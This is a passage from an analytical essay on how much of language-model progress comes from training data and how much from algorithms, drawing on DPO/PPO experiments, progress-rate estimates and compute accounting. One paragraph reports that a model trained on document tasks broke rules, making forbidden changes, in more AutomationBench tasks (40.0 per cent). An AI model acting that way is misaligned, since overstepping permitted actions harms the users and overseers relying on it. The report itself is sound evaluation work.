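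A swap needs only two of the four combinations, and the difference between their scores equals the difference between the two Shapley values. In the word-problem case, 68 − 62 = 6 and 10.5 − 4.5 = 6. A swap therefore shows which change contributes more on average, but not how much either contributes or whether they interact. *Representation and Model Contributions on Small Molecular Benchmarks* (2026), which separates two improvements to models of molecules, uses all four combinations for a stricter check. One change has the larger effect in either order only if the difference between the Shapley values exceeds the interaction. The new word problems narrowly meet this condition, with a difference of 6 and an interaction of 5.

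### Fourteen preference datasets and two algorithms

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran an early crossed experiment in post-training, reported in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They started from Tülu 2 13B, a version of Meta's Llama 2 that had already gone through SFT. It averaged 56.8 across six test categories: factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following.

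They first trained it with DPO on each of 14 preference datasets. The averages ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, and three datasets made the model worse. The lowest average came from votes collected in 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a site where volunteers compare anonymous models. Training on these votes cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1, apparently because the volunteers tended to prefer more toxic answers. The best dataset was UltraFeedback, in which a language model grades several aspects of each answer separately. Replacing those grades with a single overall grade lowered the average from 61.0 to 60.3. Dataset size had little effect. HelpSteer, with 9,270 pairs, reached 58.0, and HH-RLHF, with 158,530, reached 58.1.

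A result from Ivison and colleagues doesn't fit easily with Pan and colleagues' finding that the quality of the chosen answer matters most. When Ivison and colleagues trained on 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs written only by strong, middling or weak models, the average test scores were 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5, respectively. The two papers' different tests may explain the discrepancy, since Pan and colleagues found their largest effects on judged chat answers, while Ivison and colleagues' average also covers knowledge, code and safety.

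Ivison and colleagues then took five of the datasets, cut the larger ones to 60,908 pairs, and trained with both DPO and PPO on each. PPO's reward model learned from the same pairs, and PPO took its prompts from the same dataset, so both algorithms had the same labelled data. These are the averages:

| Dataset | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
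| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO did better on all five datasets, by an average of 0.7 points, which is the same as the difference between the two ways of using UltraFeedback's grades.

The paper doesn't divide gains into shares, but its averages are enough to calculate them. Suppose a lab moves from DPO on StackExchange, a set of answers ranked by votes on question-and-answer websites, to PPO on UltraFeedback. Its score rises from 56.7 to 62.2, a gain of 5.5 points:

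| Order of the changes | Credited to data | Credited to algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Data first | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| Algorithm first | 4.9 | 0.6 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 4.6 | 0.9 |

Data accounts for 84 per cent of the gain on average across the two orders in which data and algorithm can be changed. Its contribution is clearly larger than the algorithm's in either order, because the difference between them, 3.7 points, is far greater than the interaction of 0.6 points.

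The order matters much more if the lab moves to PPO on HH-RLHF instead. The total gain is then only 1.2 points, of which the algorithm accounts for 0.1 (8 per cent) if the data changes first and 0.6 (50 per cent) if the algorithm changes first. The paper gives one score per combination, so differences this small may be noise.

### Why 96 per cent is not a share of progress

Most of the variation among the ten averages is between datasets. The averages' squared distances from the overall mean of 58.06 add up to 44.8. Differences between the five datasets' means account for 43.1 of this (96 per cent), the difference between the two algorithms for 1.2 (3 per cent), and the interaction for the remaining 0.5. This is again a calculation from the published averages, and it does not show that data accounts for 96 per cent of post-training progress.

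Shares of variance can mislead, partly because squaring the effects exaggerates the larger one. In the four combinations of StackExchange and UltraFeedback with DPO and PPO, data accounts for 84 per cent of the gain but 96 per cent of the variance. The shares also depend on how many datasets and algorithms are compared. With five datasets and two algorithms, if the ten scores were random, the dataset would on average account for 44 per cent of the variance and the algorithm for 11 per cent.

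The choice of alternatives matters even more. The five datasets range from one that harms the model to the best of 14, while DPO and PPO are both still in use after years of competition among methods. If one keeps only StackExchange and HH-RLHF, data's share of the variance falls to 80 per cent. If one instead keeps all five datasets and adds the option of no preference training, which leaves the score at 56.8 whatever the dataset, data's share falls to 57 per cent, the algorithm's rises to 13, and the interaction accounts for 30. The interaction is large because a bad dataset lowers the score only when the model is trained on it.

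Averaging over skills hides some of the algorithm's effect too. In coding alone, PPO led DPO by 2.9 points on average and by 6.6 on Nectar, a dataset of responses ranked by GPT-4. For coding, the same calculation attributes 43 per cent to data, 37 to the algorithm and 20 to the interaction. PPO lost 8.0 points in truthfulness on Nectar, which offset its gain in coding. Its average lead of 2.3 points in safety came almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, where it lowered safety scores less than DPO did.

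Chaudhry's experiment with counting problems showed the reverse pattern. GRPO's lead over rejection sampling was about twice the largest difference between prompt sets under the same method. The prompt sets in that experiment overlapped heavily, and the algorithms had less in common. Estimating how much data or algorithms contributed to historical progress would require comparing the datasets and algorithms that labs actually used at two dates, and neither experiment chose what to compare that way.

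PPO also used much more compute than DPO, although Ivison and colleagues did not measure how much more. They tuned both methods only on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, so the settings for either method may be somewhat suboptimal on the other three datasets.

### Better graders and better prompts

Ivison and colleagues went on to change PPO's reward model and its prompts. The reward models themselves form a small crossed design, with two sizes and two sets of training pairs. RewardBench tests how well a reward model picks the better of two answers, and the last column gives the average of the language model trained with it:

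| Reward model | Training pairs | RewardBench | Trained model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters | UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |
| 13 billion parameters | Mixture of six datasets | 79.8 | 61.6 |
| 70 billion parameters | UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 62.8 |
| 70 billion parameters | Mixture of six datasets | 73.9 | 61.8 |

The larger set of pairs raised the small reward model's RewardBench score by 18.8 points and the large one's by only 0.3, so the effect of the data depended strongly on model size. These differences hardly affected the language model, whose average score stayed between 61.6 and 62.8. The large UltraFeedback reward model helped mainly in school mathematics, where the GSM8K score rose from 53 to 58 per cent.

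The effect of the prompts also depended on the reward model. The GSM8K score rose from 46 per cent before preference training to 62 per cent with prompts from GSM8K's training set and a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The small UltraFeedback reward model did worse on prompts unlike those in its training data. Adding mathematics and coding prompts to the mix lowered the average score for general performance by 0.3 to 0.7 points with every reward model.

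Ivison and colleagues rank the four components by importance as data, algorithm, reward model and prompts. This order fits the range of options they tried, but a check on Llama 3 shows that it could easily change with another base model. PPO again beat DPO, by 64.9 to 64.1 in the paper's table, although the text has DPO ahead. Prompts, the lowest-ranked component, made the largest difference on Llama 3. The mixed prompts lowered its average from 65.8 to 58.9, whereas they had lowered Llama 2's by only 0.4 points with the large grader.

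### Seven model recipes and seven text collections

A pretraining experiment published in 2026 comes closer to measuring historical progress, because each recipe and dataset it compares represents a particular year. For every year from 2019 to 2025, it used one openly published model recipe, including the architecture, optimizer and learning-rate schedule, and one public collection of training text. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The text collections run from OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a heavily filtered selection from the web.

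The experimenters trained all 49 combinations with about 3 × 10^18 arithmetic operations each, and trained further models with 10^17 to 10^19 operations to see how scores rise with compute. They compared the models on OLMES, an average of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. They couldn't compare how well the models predict text, since any test text would resemble some of the training collections more than others.

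At the largest budget, six years of better data gave the same improvement as 12.0 times the compute, and six years of better recipes gave the same improvement as 3.7 times the compute. The two kinds of improvement looked nearly independent. A sum of one effect per recipe and one per text collection explained 88 per cent of the variance in the 49 scores, whereas it would explain about 25 per cent if the scores were random. The other 12 per cent contains both interaction and noise, which can't be separated because each combination was run only once.

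If the gains were also independent in compute, together they should be worth 12.0 × 3.7, or about 44 times the compute. But the measured joint gain was 1.57 times a year, which compounds to about 15 times over six years. If both separate gains start from the 2019 baseline, the 2025 recipe is worth 3.7 times the compute on the old text but only about 15 / 12 = 1.25 times on the new text.

Effects can add up perfectly in the score and still not multiply in compute. Say the old combination scores 20 per cent with 1 unit of compute, 40 with 10 units and 50 with 100, and rises evenly with the logarithm of compute in between. A new recipe adds 5 points at every budget, and new data adds 10. These are the amounts of compute needed to reach 50 per cent:

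| Combination | Compute needed | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Old recipe, old data | 100 | 1 |
| New recipe, old data | 32 | 3.2 |
| Old recipe, new data | 10 | 10 |
| Both new | 5.6 | 18 |

The product of the separate gains is 32, but the joint gain is 18, because the curve is steeper at small budgets and each further point there saves less compute. The actual experiment may have a different explanation. A model with both improvements reaches the baseline's score with a fifteenth of the compute, and some improvements may help less at that size. Either way, whether two gains are independent, and what share of the total each contributes, depends on the unit. The recipes and the data barely interact when measured in benchmark points, but they seem to overlap a great deal when measured in compute.

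The experiment's small scale limits how far its results apply to leading models. Its largest compute budget is about a thirty-thousandth of GPT-3's. Small models have little capacity to waste on bad text, so filtering may help them more than it helps large ones. Many architectural improvements also keep very large runs stable, a benefit that small runs don't measure. The results depend on the benchmark as well. Models trained on the Pile, which includes many scientific papers, legal opinions and computer programs, scored much worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because the OLMES benchmark tests little of that material.

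The larger difference between this experiment and post-training is in the data. Its text collections are mostly different selections from the same web crawl. The experiment includes no expert-written answers, synthetic traces or graded tasks, so its ratio of 12.0 to 3.7 can't be assumed to apply to post-training.

### The base model as a third factor

A post-training grid also has to vary the base model, because a dataset's value depends on which model is trained on it. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama and a Qwen model with DPO on the same five preference datasets, using the same settings. The Tülu 3 preference data improved both models most, adding 3.9 points to Llama's average over 14 benchmarks and 3.0 to Qwen's. A set of programming pairs added 1.6 points to Qwen's average but only 0.1 to Llama's, and Llama's score on a test of school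 science fell by almost ten points.

Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape...*, did the same for SFT on a larger scale, with ten base models and ten datasets of 1,000 examples each. Some effects were common to all models. For example, mathematics data helped with mathematics, and five underlying patterns explained more than 90 per cent of the variation. But two datasets with similar effects on one model could have conflicting effects on another. The best predictor of a dataset's value was how well the base model could already predict its text, which depends on both the model and the dataset.

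The ranking of algorithms also depends on the base model. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared eight algorithms on Qwen2.5 models of four sizes, though not every algorithm at every size. The study used about 240 training runs, including a separate comparison of 20 variants of DPO. At 1.5 billion parameters, SimPO, a DPO variant that needs no reference model, scored 38.7 per cent on GSM8K, while SFT scored 54.4 per cent. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO scored 85.8 per cent and SFT scored 76.4 per cent.

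Much of that reversal seems to come from formatting. The main scores count an answer only if it follows the expected format. With a more lenient way of extracting answers, SimPO's score at 7 billion parameters would be 4.9 points lower and SFT's 3.9 points higher, which would leave SimPO ahead by less than one point. Li's comparison also mixes some data differences into the algorithm's effect, because SFT was trained on GSM8K's reference solutions and the preference methods on pairs of the models' own answers.

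### What a post-training grid would need

Nobody appears to have published a post-training equivalent of the recipe-by-text grid. Li's study is the closest in size but does not vary the data, and the studies by Djuhera and colleagues and by Harada and colleagues do not meaningfully vary the algorithm. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* says the field lacks a common language for connecting data, feedback, optimizers, base models and budgets, which makes it hard to assemble a grid from published results.

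One axis would contain a typical training recipe for each year, such as SFT followed by PPO for 2022, DPO for 2023, the three stages of Tülu 3 for 2024 and a large-scale recipe like ScaleRL for 2025. The other would contain typical datasets from the same years, with their prompts, answers and graders. Choosing both the recipes and the datasets by date, before seeing any results, would avoid the mismatch between bad datasets and good algorithms in Ivison and colleagues' comparison.

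The base models should differ in prior knowledge, and researchers should know what text they were pretrained on. A base model from 2025 may have been pretrained on the 2023 datasets, in which case training on them again would appear to achieve little. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) varies prior knowledge deliberately by fine-tuning copies of a base model towards or away from the desired behaviour before reinforcement learning. This lets researchers set how probable the behaviour is at the start.

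Every combination also needs its own tuning, with the same number of trials. Otherwise the grid would favour combinations that suit the default settings. One such setting, the number of passes over the data, made a large difference in Kopiczko and colleagues' experiment. The tuning should use different problems from the final tests.

Some of those tests should be very different from the training data. In Li's study, the gap between the best and worst of five algorithms was 19.3 points on GSM8K, which supplied the training problems, but only 0.5 points on the harder MATH benchmark. The measured effect of the algorithm in a grid can therefore depend heavily on which benchmark is used for scoring.

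Measuring an interaction takes more repeated runs than measuring a simple difference, because it combines the noise of four scores instead of two. In Li's DPO runs at 1.5 billion parameters, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.6 points. To detect an interaction of 0.6 points, as in the StackExchange and UltraFeedback example, researchers would need about 16 runs of each combination. The repeated runs must also use different seeds. Li found that a fault in how the training software passed on the seed had made supposedly different runs identical, so the results looked perfectly stable.

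A difference must be even larger to stand out from noise if the researcher found it by searching a large grid for the most striking result. *The Free-Recipe Limit* (2026) estimates that, for a difference between two single runs, the threshold is more than four times as high in this case as when the researcher chose the comparison in advance.

A full grid of four recipes, four datasets, three base models and three seeds requires 144 runs, and six tuning trials for each of the 48 combinations of recipe, dataset and base model add 288. Li's runs took about one GPU-hour each, so the whole grid would take less than 500 GPU-hours at that rate. If each run instead took 16,000 GPU-hours, as one ScaleRL comparison run did, the grid would take about seven million.

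Researchers can reduce the number of runs by training only a balanced selection of combinations, as Sengupta did with 16 of 32, but they then cannot tell some effects apart, even if they repeat the runs. Suppose a study has two datasets, two update rules and two base models, and trains four of the eight combinations. In the usual balanced selection, the effect of the data is mixed up with the interaction between the update rule and the base model. Sengupta's five-factor design avoids this because each single effect is mixed up only with a four-way interaction, which is usually small. A post-training study that cuts too many combinations would be unable to isolate the interactions it set out to measure.

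### Combinations that cannot exist

Any recent pretraining recipe can train on any text. In post-training, many methods need a particular kind of data:

| Data | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers | Yes | Only with worse answers to compare | Only if a program can check the results |
| Preference pairs | Yes, on the chosen answers | Yes | Only if a program can check the results |
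| Problems with a checker | Only after someone writes solutions | Only after someone collects good and bad attempts | Yes |

Researchers can fill some of the gaps by converting the data. Ivison and colleagues made preference pairs from PRM800K, a collection of graded mathematics solutions, by matching a correct attempt with a wrong one to the same problem. But a conversion adds something that the original dataset didn't contain. If a strong model writes the missing solutions, its skill is counted as part of the data, and the result depends on which model the researchers picked.

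Other gaps can't be filled because the algorithm can't be used on the data. For example, RLVR can't be run on conversations about grief or holiday plans, which have no answers that a program can verify. Researchers could train a reward model on people's preferences and use it for reinforcement learning, but this would be a different method with a different grader.

The Shapley value becomes arbitrary when a combination of data and algorithm is missing. Suppose SFT on an old set of conversations leads to a mathematics score of 60, SFT on solutions to new graded problems leads to 64, and RLVR on those problems leads to 75. The fourth combination, RLVR on the old conversations, doesn't exist, so its score has to be assumed. If one assumes that it would have left the score at 60, data gets 9.5 points of the 15-point gain and the algorithm gets 5.5. If one assumes that training without a valid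 grader would have lowered the score to 50, data gets 14.5 and the algorithm gets 0.5.

The three real scores measure the gains for only one order of changes. The new problems added 4 points under the old method, and the new method then added 11 points on the new problems. Researchers whose grid includes RLVR could report such sequential gains wherever a combination is missing, and reserve Shapley values for the blocks where every run is possible.

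## Can the split be read off released models and developers' own accounts?

Outsiders cannot rerun a lab's 2023 post-training with its 2025 data, but they can use released models' scores, release dates and estimated training compute to estimate how quickly the compute needed for a given score falls. Central estimates range from a factor of about 3 to a factor of about 60 a year. This wide range makes forecasting harder. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) modelled whether AI research could keep accelerating with no extra computers or researchers, and found that knowing the rate would resolve 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the answer, more than all the other inputs combined. Even with an exact rate, we still would not know how much of the progress is due to data.

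### Two ways to estimate a rate

The simpler method is to pick a score, find the first model that reached it, and then find each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before. If a score of 40 took 100 units of compute in January 2024 and 10 units in January 2025, the rate is a tenfold reduction in compute per year.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) estimates how fast the compute needed to reach a given score fell, using models released between 2023 and 2025 and an index that averages ten benchmarks. Across the score thresholds, the median fall was 16-fold a year and a weighted mean was 57-fold, but individual thresholds ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. The trend line behind the highest figure starts with xAI's Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same threshold about a week later with far less compute, and no advance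 made in that week can explain the difference. Leaving out Grok 3 and another very large model lowered the mean to 44-fold but left the median unchanged. Scher's best guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

The other method is to assume a formula and fit it to all the models at once. In its simplest form,

score = k × log10(compute) + b

where k is the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds, and b stands for the quality of the software. Suppose k is 10, and a new model scores 5 points more than an old one trained with the same compute. Then b has risen by 5, which is worth 10^(5/10), or about 3.2 times the compute.

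Ho and colleagues used a more detailed formula of this kind for their 2024 estimate of a factor of 3 per year, which covers only pretraining from 2012 to 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper by Ho and others, uses the simple form and gets a factor of 6 per year. Scher points out that its value of k comes from only 12 models in three generations of Meta's Llama, and that the result is very sensitive to k.

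Fitting a formula also requires assumptions that may be false. In a February 2026 piece for Epoch AI, Anson Ho concedes that one of his papers assumed all labs had equally good software at any given date. Parker Whitfill, a critic Ho cites, says the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower than that paper's estimate.

### Why neither method can see the data

Say that b is the sum of two parts, one for the algorithm and one for the data:

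score = k × log10(compute) + algorithm + data

If the scores of models trained with equal compute rise by 10 points over a year, the algorithms may have added all 10, the data may have added all 10, or each may have added 5. All three explanations predict the same scores, so collecting more models doesn't help as long as each new release combines newer algorithms with newer data. The record-holder method has the same problem because it shows only that a later model needed less compute.

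Separating the effects of data and algorithms requires models that combine old data with new algorithms, or new data with old algorithms. Patel and Han (2026) trained such models for pretraining in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, using the grid of seven recipes and seven text collections described earlier. Released models must include some of these combinations too, because labs don't all upgrade their data and their algorithms at the same time. But developers publish so little about their data that nobody could label the models correctly.

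Prices don't separate data improvements from algorithmic ones either. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. After adjusting for competition and cheaper hardware, the researchers were left with a factor of about 3 per year, which they attribute to algorithmic efficiency. But better data can also lower the price by letting a smaller, cheaper model reach the same score, so the remaining decline also mixes the two kinds of improvement.

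Ho's suspicion that better data accounts for most of the progress therefore rests on a plausibility argument. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If software efficiency had grown tenfold each year, the later model's software would be about a million times more efficient, yet the two models' algorithms look fairly similar. Another explanation he offers, besides better data, is that some algorithms help more at larger scales. But capabilities also improved over the year before he wrote, without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does. Still, some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and found very fast progress anyway, so he isn't sure that this explanation fits the numbers.

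### A missing number for post-training

The best-known figure for post-training is Epoch AI's estimate for o1. Epoch fitted a curve to the scores and pretraining compute of OpenAI's earlier models, then used it to convert o1's score into an equivalent amount of compute. On GPQA Diamond, o1 scored as well as the curve predicts for a model with about 9 times GPT-4o's pretraining compute. A comparison of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a central estimate of about 10 times, with a range of 1 to 100.

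This is the size of a single step, so it can't be compared with a yearly rate. It also includes the benefit of letting the model think for longer when it answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, so the researchers could separate the two effects, which were roughly equal. A tenfold gain would then consist of a factor of about 3.2 from longer thinking and another 3.2 from training (3.2 × 3.2 ≈ 10), and the training part still mixes data improvements with algorithmic ones.

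These are the main estimates:

| Source | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3 times a year (95% interval 1.5 to 64) | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 times a year (2 to 50 across model families) | Mostly pretraining |
| Scher | 16 times a year (median) or 57 (weighted mean) | Scores after post-training, but mostly pretraining compute, 2023 to 2025 |
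| *The Price of Progress* | 3 times a year | Cost of running open models |
| Epoch AI on o1 | About 10 times, once | Reasoning training and longer thinking |
| Ho's best guess, February 2026 | 10 times a year (80% interval 2 to 50) | All training, including post-training |

Ho's guess is the only yearly rate in the table meant to include post-training compute, and it is his judgement because developers rarely publish how much compute they use after pretraining. Suppose two models each had 100 units of pretraining compute, and the newer one scores as high as the old recipe would have with 300 units, so its software looks 3 times as efficient. The true figure is 300 / 200 = 1.5 if its developer used another 100 units on reinforcement learning, or 300 / 105, about 2.9, if the developer used only 5.

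Estimating a rate for post-training alone would also require knowing how much post-training compute two labs needed, in different years, to get the same improvement from comparable base models. The only yearly figure Ho lists for post-training is 3 times, which Anthropic calls an "informal estimate" and doesn't explain.

Scher excludes post-training compute, assuming that it was below 10 per cent of pretraining compute for the vast majority of the models. That may be fair for most models of 2023 and 2024, but it has become a less safe assumption. According to *AI software progress*, an index of Epoch AI's research, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on scaling up the post-training of a smaller model.

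Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used a different method that doesn't need post-training compute. They gathered several thousand post-trained models and estimated, for each level of pretraining compute, the score that only the top 2 per cent of models exceed. If this boundary rises over time, post-training, or the base models it starts from, must have improved. On four of six benchmarks the boundary hardly moved from one period to the next, while on hard mathematics problems it kept rising.

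This may be consistent with a rate of 10 times a year, because the later periods were only three months long. Over three months, that rate is a factor of 1.8, which may be too small to show on a curve that spans many orders of magnitude of compute. Post-training had more room to help on mathematics and instruction following, where base models were far below the boundary, than on knowledge tests, where they were already close to it. Zhang and colleagues state that the boundary reflects both the post-training methods and the data curation of its time, so its rise in mathematics could come from either.

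Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports a similar pattern. Three of its four measures show faster progress in recent years, and these three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where labs have focused their training and a program can check the answers. The fourth, which gives models five attempts at unusual machine-learning tasks without outside tools, shows no acceleration. Better reinforcement learning algorithms would produce this pattern, but so would a larger supply of graded tasks.

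### Is the "secret sauce" data?

Some labs get much higher scores than others from the same compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured these differences for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their outcome is the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, converted to log-odds:

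log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log10(compute) + period + developer + remainder

A period or developer term of size t is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(t / 0.79). The term for the last period, from July 2024 to March 2025, is 0.69, so the progress shared by all developers since the first period is equivalent to 7.5 times the compute. That averages about 3.5 times a year over the roughly 20 months between the middles of the two periods. The progress probably wasn't even, though, because the term for the period in between is already 0.70. Taken at face value, these terms imply that all the shared progress happened between the first and middle periods and then stopped.

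The developer terms are larger. Compared with small developers, DeepSeek used its compute 2.3 times as efficiently and Microsoft 60.5 times, and the highest figure for any developer is about 61. Even after these adjustments, models from the same developer differ widely, with the 90th percentile 41 times as efficient as the 10th.

In principle, all of this could be data. Mertens and colleagues define a developer's "secret sauce" to include high-quality datasets and teacher models as well as fine-tuning strategies and good engineering. Microsoft's best-known small models of the period were the Phi series, which Millidge uses as an example of what synthetic data can do. The smallest model from a major developer to reach 15 per cent on MMLU-Pro was Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down and distilling a larger model, so part of its apparent efficiency depends on the compute used to train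 the teacher.

Mertens and colleagues often had no compute figures for fine-tuning, so they gave many fine-tuned models the compute of their base model. If two labs fine-tune the same base model and one has much better examples, both models enter the regression with identical compute, and the advantage from the better examples ends up in the developer term or the remainder. The advantage from a better update rule would end up in the same place, so the regression can't confirm that these advantages come from data.

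The wide spread within companies is some evidence that a secret algorithm isn't the whole explanation, because a company that had one could use it in all its models. In hard mathematics the spread rises to 186-fold, and Mertens and colleagues suggest that some developers deliberately targeted the subject, which usually involves collecting more problems and solutions. But errors in the compute estimates and changes in a company's methods over time also widen the spread.

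The developer figures also depend on which models are in the sample. Microsoft's advantage over DeepSeek is about 26-fold across all models, but the coefficients for the larger half of the models from major developers imply only about 1.3-fold. The difference could arise because carefully chosen data mainly helps small models, as Patel and Han suspect for pretraining. It could also be noise, since the larger half contains only 61 models from ten companies.

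Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of frontier performance to training compute, which grew about 5,000-fold in the top-scoring model between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. They had to rely on outsiders' guesses for the compute of leading proprietary models. They also left out reasoning models, so the result is weak evidence about the kind of post-training that has dominated since.

### What remains after the known algorithms

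Gundlach and colleagues added up the gains from known algorithms to see how much of the 22,000-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues estimate for 2012 to 2023 remained unexplained. Their total excluded data selection, so the remainder might seem to be the gain from data selection.

The gains overlapped considerably. Multiplying the results of separate ablations predicted a total of 21.7 times, but a model with all the changes together was only 7.9 times as efficient as the old LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues scaled down the smaller gains to allow for this overlap. They then extrapolated to the amount of compute used in 2023:

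| Change | Gain at 2023 compute |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352 times |
| A better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 times |
| All other changes on the list | 2.6 times |
| Together | About 3,360 times |

The two largest gains grow with compute and make up 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale. The known algorithms yield far smaller gains at small scales. The remaining factor is 22,000 / 3,360, or about 6.5.

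In the paper's first version, from November 2025, the known algorithms accounted for a factor of 6,930 and the leftover was only about 3. The leftover doubled because the researchers revised their extrapolation, which runs from experiments with at most about 10^18 operations to models trained with more than 10^22. The leftover is too unstable to be a good measure of anything, and the paper lists tokenizers and many small innovations as other possible contributors to it.

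One of the paper's coauthors raised a more basic objection in an online discussion, warning against treating the leftover as data's share because the whole calculation uses prediction error, not performance on tasks. Developers choose much of their data to improve performance on tasks. A model that has learned to solve the baker's problem reliably may be no better at predicting ordinary web pages, and its improvement would then appear in neither the 22,000 nor the leftover. Gundlach and colleagues say that instruction tuning makes a model more useful without making pretraining more efficient. The calculation therefore leaves out nearly all of post-training, both data and algorithms.

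They also show that when gains depend on scale, the rate of progress depends on the reference model. One example is a series of transformers, each trained with more compute than the last, that use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token. The series becomes about 63 per cent more efficient every year relative to LSTMs, but it is always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so its yearly rate of progress relative to them is zero. Anyone who claims that data contributes a certain percentage of yearly progress would also need to name the reference model.

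### What developers credit

Developers can see their own datasets and failed experiments, so they know things that regressions can't recover. The clearest recent statement of where gains came from is in Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5*, the announcement of an open model released in February 2026. Its developers write that the post-training gains over Qwen3 came primarily from "extensive scaling of virtually all RL tasks and environments we could conceive". They add that they focused on making the environments harder and more general rather than optimizing for particular benchmarks.

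Under the file test, that is a statement in favour of data. It also agrees with He and colleagues' experiments, in which more environments helped even with the number of updates held fixed. But training on many more tasks normally also takes more compute, and Alibaba Cloud reports no run that spent the same compute on fewer environments. The supporting chart shows the model's average rank on five agent benchmarks, not how many points it gained.

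Other things changed between the two models. Alibaba rebuilt its reinforcement learning software and reports that training became 3 to 5 times faster, so the same machines could process several times as many rollouts in a day. The base model also improved, scoring 43.3 on a software repair test before any post-training, compared with 31.8 for the largest open Qwen3 base model. A stronger base model could easily gain more from training in the same environments.

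Companies also choose what to disclose. A company can say it built many environments without giving competitors much to copy, whereas describing a new update rule may give away its whole advantage. Alibaba's statement is good evidence that its developers considered environments worth a large effort, but an ablation would be needed to support the word "primarily".

Surge AI, which sells training data and so has an interest in the result, has published something closer to an experiment. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) used reinforcement learning to train five versions of an open Nvidia model. Each version used a different set of expert-built tasks and almost the same training recipe. Gains on the twelve main benchmarks ranged from 4.5 to 13.8 points.

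Each comparison is with the model before this training, so the gains combine the effect of the particular tasks with the effect of simply doing more reinforcement learning. One additional test, AutomationBench, which covers office work carried out through software tools, gives a rough idea of how much depends on the tasks. The version trained on tool use gained 12.7 points. The version trained to answer questions about PDF documents gained 8.0, nearly two thirds as much, although its training included none of those tools.

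One effect of the tool-use tasks was that the model worked more carefully. Their grader penalized forbidden changes, and the share of AutomationBench tasks in which the model broke a rule fell from 37.3 to 32.5 per cent. With the document tasks, that share rose from 34.7 to 40.0 per cent, even though the model completed more tasks.

Some of the improvement may also come from the model's familiarity with the software around it. The version trained on programming gained 6.3 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, when it ran in one of the two programs used during training. In a different program it gained 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error. Mehta and Chen didn't train a version on an equal number of ordinary, cheaply produced tasks, so it is unclear how much of the gain depended on having experts write the tasks.

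## Who should be charged for the compute and labour behind the data?

A compute-equivalent gain compares the compute that two methods need to reach the same score, and researchers usually count only the final training run. That is reasonable for a new optimizer, which takes no extra compute or labour to use once it is published. But a teacher model may have used more compute to write a dataset than the student uses to learn from it, or a lab may have paid experts for months of work on it.

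Suppose a lab wants a 7-billion-parameter model to reach a certain score in mathematics. Reinforcement learning would take 4.2 × 10^21 arithmetic operations. Instead, the lab has a teacher model write one million synthetic traces of 10,000 tokens each, and the student reaches the same score through SFT on them. The teacher uses 37 billion parameters for each token.

Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and generating text takes about two, because it skips the step that works out how to change the weights. The costs are then:

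- training the student: 6 × 7 billion × 10 billion tokens = 4.2 × 10^20
- writing the traces: 2 × 37 billion × 10 billion tokens = 7.4 × 10^20
- pretraining the teacher: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion tokens = 3.3 × 10^24

| Costs charged to the SFT method | Operations | Gain over reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 4.2 × 10^20 | 10 |
| Training, and writing the traces | 1.16 × 10^21 | 3.6 |
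| Training, writing, and a judge of the teacher's size that reads every trace | 1.9 × 10^21 | 2.2 |
| Training, writing, and a thousandth of the teacher's pretraining | 4.4 × 10^21 | 0.94 |
| Training, writing, and all of the teacher's pretraining | 3.3 × 10^24 | 0.0013 |

The same dataset can cut the compute needed for training by a factor of ten or increase it nearly 800-fold, depending on what the lab counts. The comparison in the first row is also uneven, because the 4.2 × 10^21 operations for reinforcement learning include generating the training answers, while the SFT figure leaves out generating its traces. Including them makes a factor of 3.6 a better starting point than 10.

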